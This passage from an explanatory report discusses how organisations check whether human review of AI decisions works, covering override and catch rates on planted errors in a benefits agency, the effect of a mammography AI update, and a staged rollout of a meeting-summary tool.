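A normal override rate doesn't prove that the review works, since officials who change 348 claims may have changed the wrong ones. The calculation also needs an up-to-date value for p. With the updated model, a catch rate of 75% and the same wrong-override rate, officials would change only about 199 claims a month, so managers should expect overrides to drop. At an error rate of 4%, there is a 13% chance that a batch of 50 claims contains no errors, so Ghanem's argument that someone who never overrides a model with a known error rate is not really reviewing may not hold for small batches.

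Falling review times are another sign. If opening and reading the documents takes at least a minute, an official who decides in 20 seconds hasn't read them. But a fall from three minutes to two may only mean that officials have become more experienced or that the software now shows the evidence more clearly. Steady times don't prove careful work either, because an official may leave a claim open while doing something else.

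A falling catch rate on planted errors is more direct evidence. With 250 planted errors a month and a catch rate near 80%, a difference of more than about 7 percentage points between two months is unlikely to be due to chance. The catch rate doesn't show why reviewers are missing more errors. It may also stay high if they have learned to recognise the planted ones. Ghanem recommends keeping the set of planted errors confidential and changing it regularly.

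Ghanem also lists seven conditions for effective review, with ways to check each.

| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on planted errors when reviewers work without the model |
| Time | Median review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
| Information | Decision records with missing evidence, sources or uncertainty |
| Judgement before advice | Share of decisions with a judgement recorded first; how often it differs from the model's |
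| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted errors over time; override rate compared with the model's error rate |
| Independence | Whether reviewers report to the team that builds or runs the model |
| Power to stop the system | Time taken to stop it in practice drills |

Checking officials' competence without the model helps explain a falling catch rate. If they still find planted errors, they have probably become less careful when they use the model. If they miss the errors, they may have lost the skill or never had it, and need training.

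Ghanem sets no thresholds for these checks and reports no experiment, so nobody knows how well they predict final errors. None of them measures wrong overrides directly. Also, not every condition applies to every system. In the benefits example, officials see the model's output from the start. To check whether they had reached a judgement before seeing it, the agency would have to change its process and probably allow more than three minutes per claim.

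### Retesting after a model update

MASAI used version 1.7 of the AI Transpara. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's main results appeared. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 past examinations from Norway. The AI scores each examination from 1 to 10, and in MASAI only those scoring 10 got a second reading.

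| Examinations with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 117,709 examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| 737 cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| 200 interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| 3,071 false alarms by radiologists | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version is better overall, but not in every case. It raised the scores of 58 cancers found at screening to 10 and lowered the scores of 11 others from 10. Under MASAI's rule, those 11 would now get one reading instead of two. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 fell below it, so the total scoring 10 fell by only one.

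The new version also gave its highest score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled. Seeing those scores might have made the radiologists more confident in their mistaken recalls. Larsen and colleagues could not test this, because the radiologists had read the images years earlier without the AI. They conclude that the update's effect on recalls and false alarms is unknown.

An organization can't repeat a five-year trial for every update, but it can do a smaller retest. The benefits agency could proceed as follows:

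1. Run the old and new versions on the same closed claims, and examine every claim that only the new version gets wrong.
2. Check the new version against the model's limits, including those for self-employed people and wrongful refusals.
3. Replace the planted errors with typical mistakes of the new version.
4. Use the new version for a small share of live claims, and measure q and h again.
5. Extend it to all claims once the evidence shows that the final error limit holds.

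Recidiviz introduces its software in similar stages. The table shows the stages for a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings, such as those between parole officers and the people they supervise.

| Stage | Officers using the tool | Share checked by Recidiviz staff | Meetings per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 100% | Up to 20 |
| 2 | Up to 5 | 100% | Up to 50 |
| 3 | Up to 10 | 10%, including everything flagged | Up to 200 |
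| 4 | Up to 20 | A statistical sample | No limit |

From the second stage on, a separate AI also evaluates the outputs. The limits on "bad" and "partial" outputs get stricter at each stage, and a sustained rise in errors returns the tool to the previous stage. Staff keep checking samples after the full release because, Inagaki notes, the underlying models can change unpredictably. Inagaki does not give the limits or the error rates achieved, so the account shows how to organize a gradual release but not how well it works.

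The early stages limit how many people a faulty model can affect, but they produce evidence slowly. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of outputs are bad, staff would need to check about 300 in a row without finding a bad one. That takes 15 weeks at 20 meetings a week and six weeks at 50. An organization that can't wait that long has to test the model on past cases as well as live ones.
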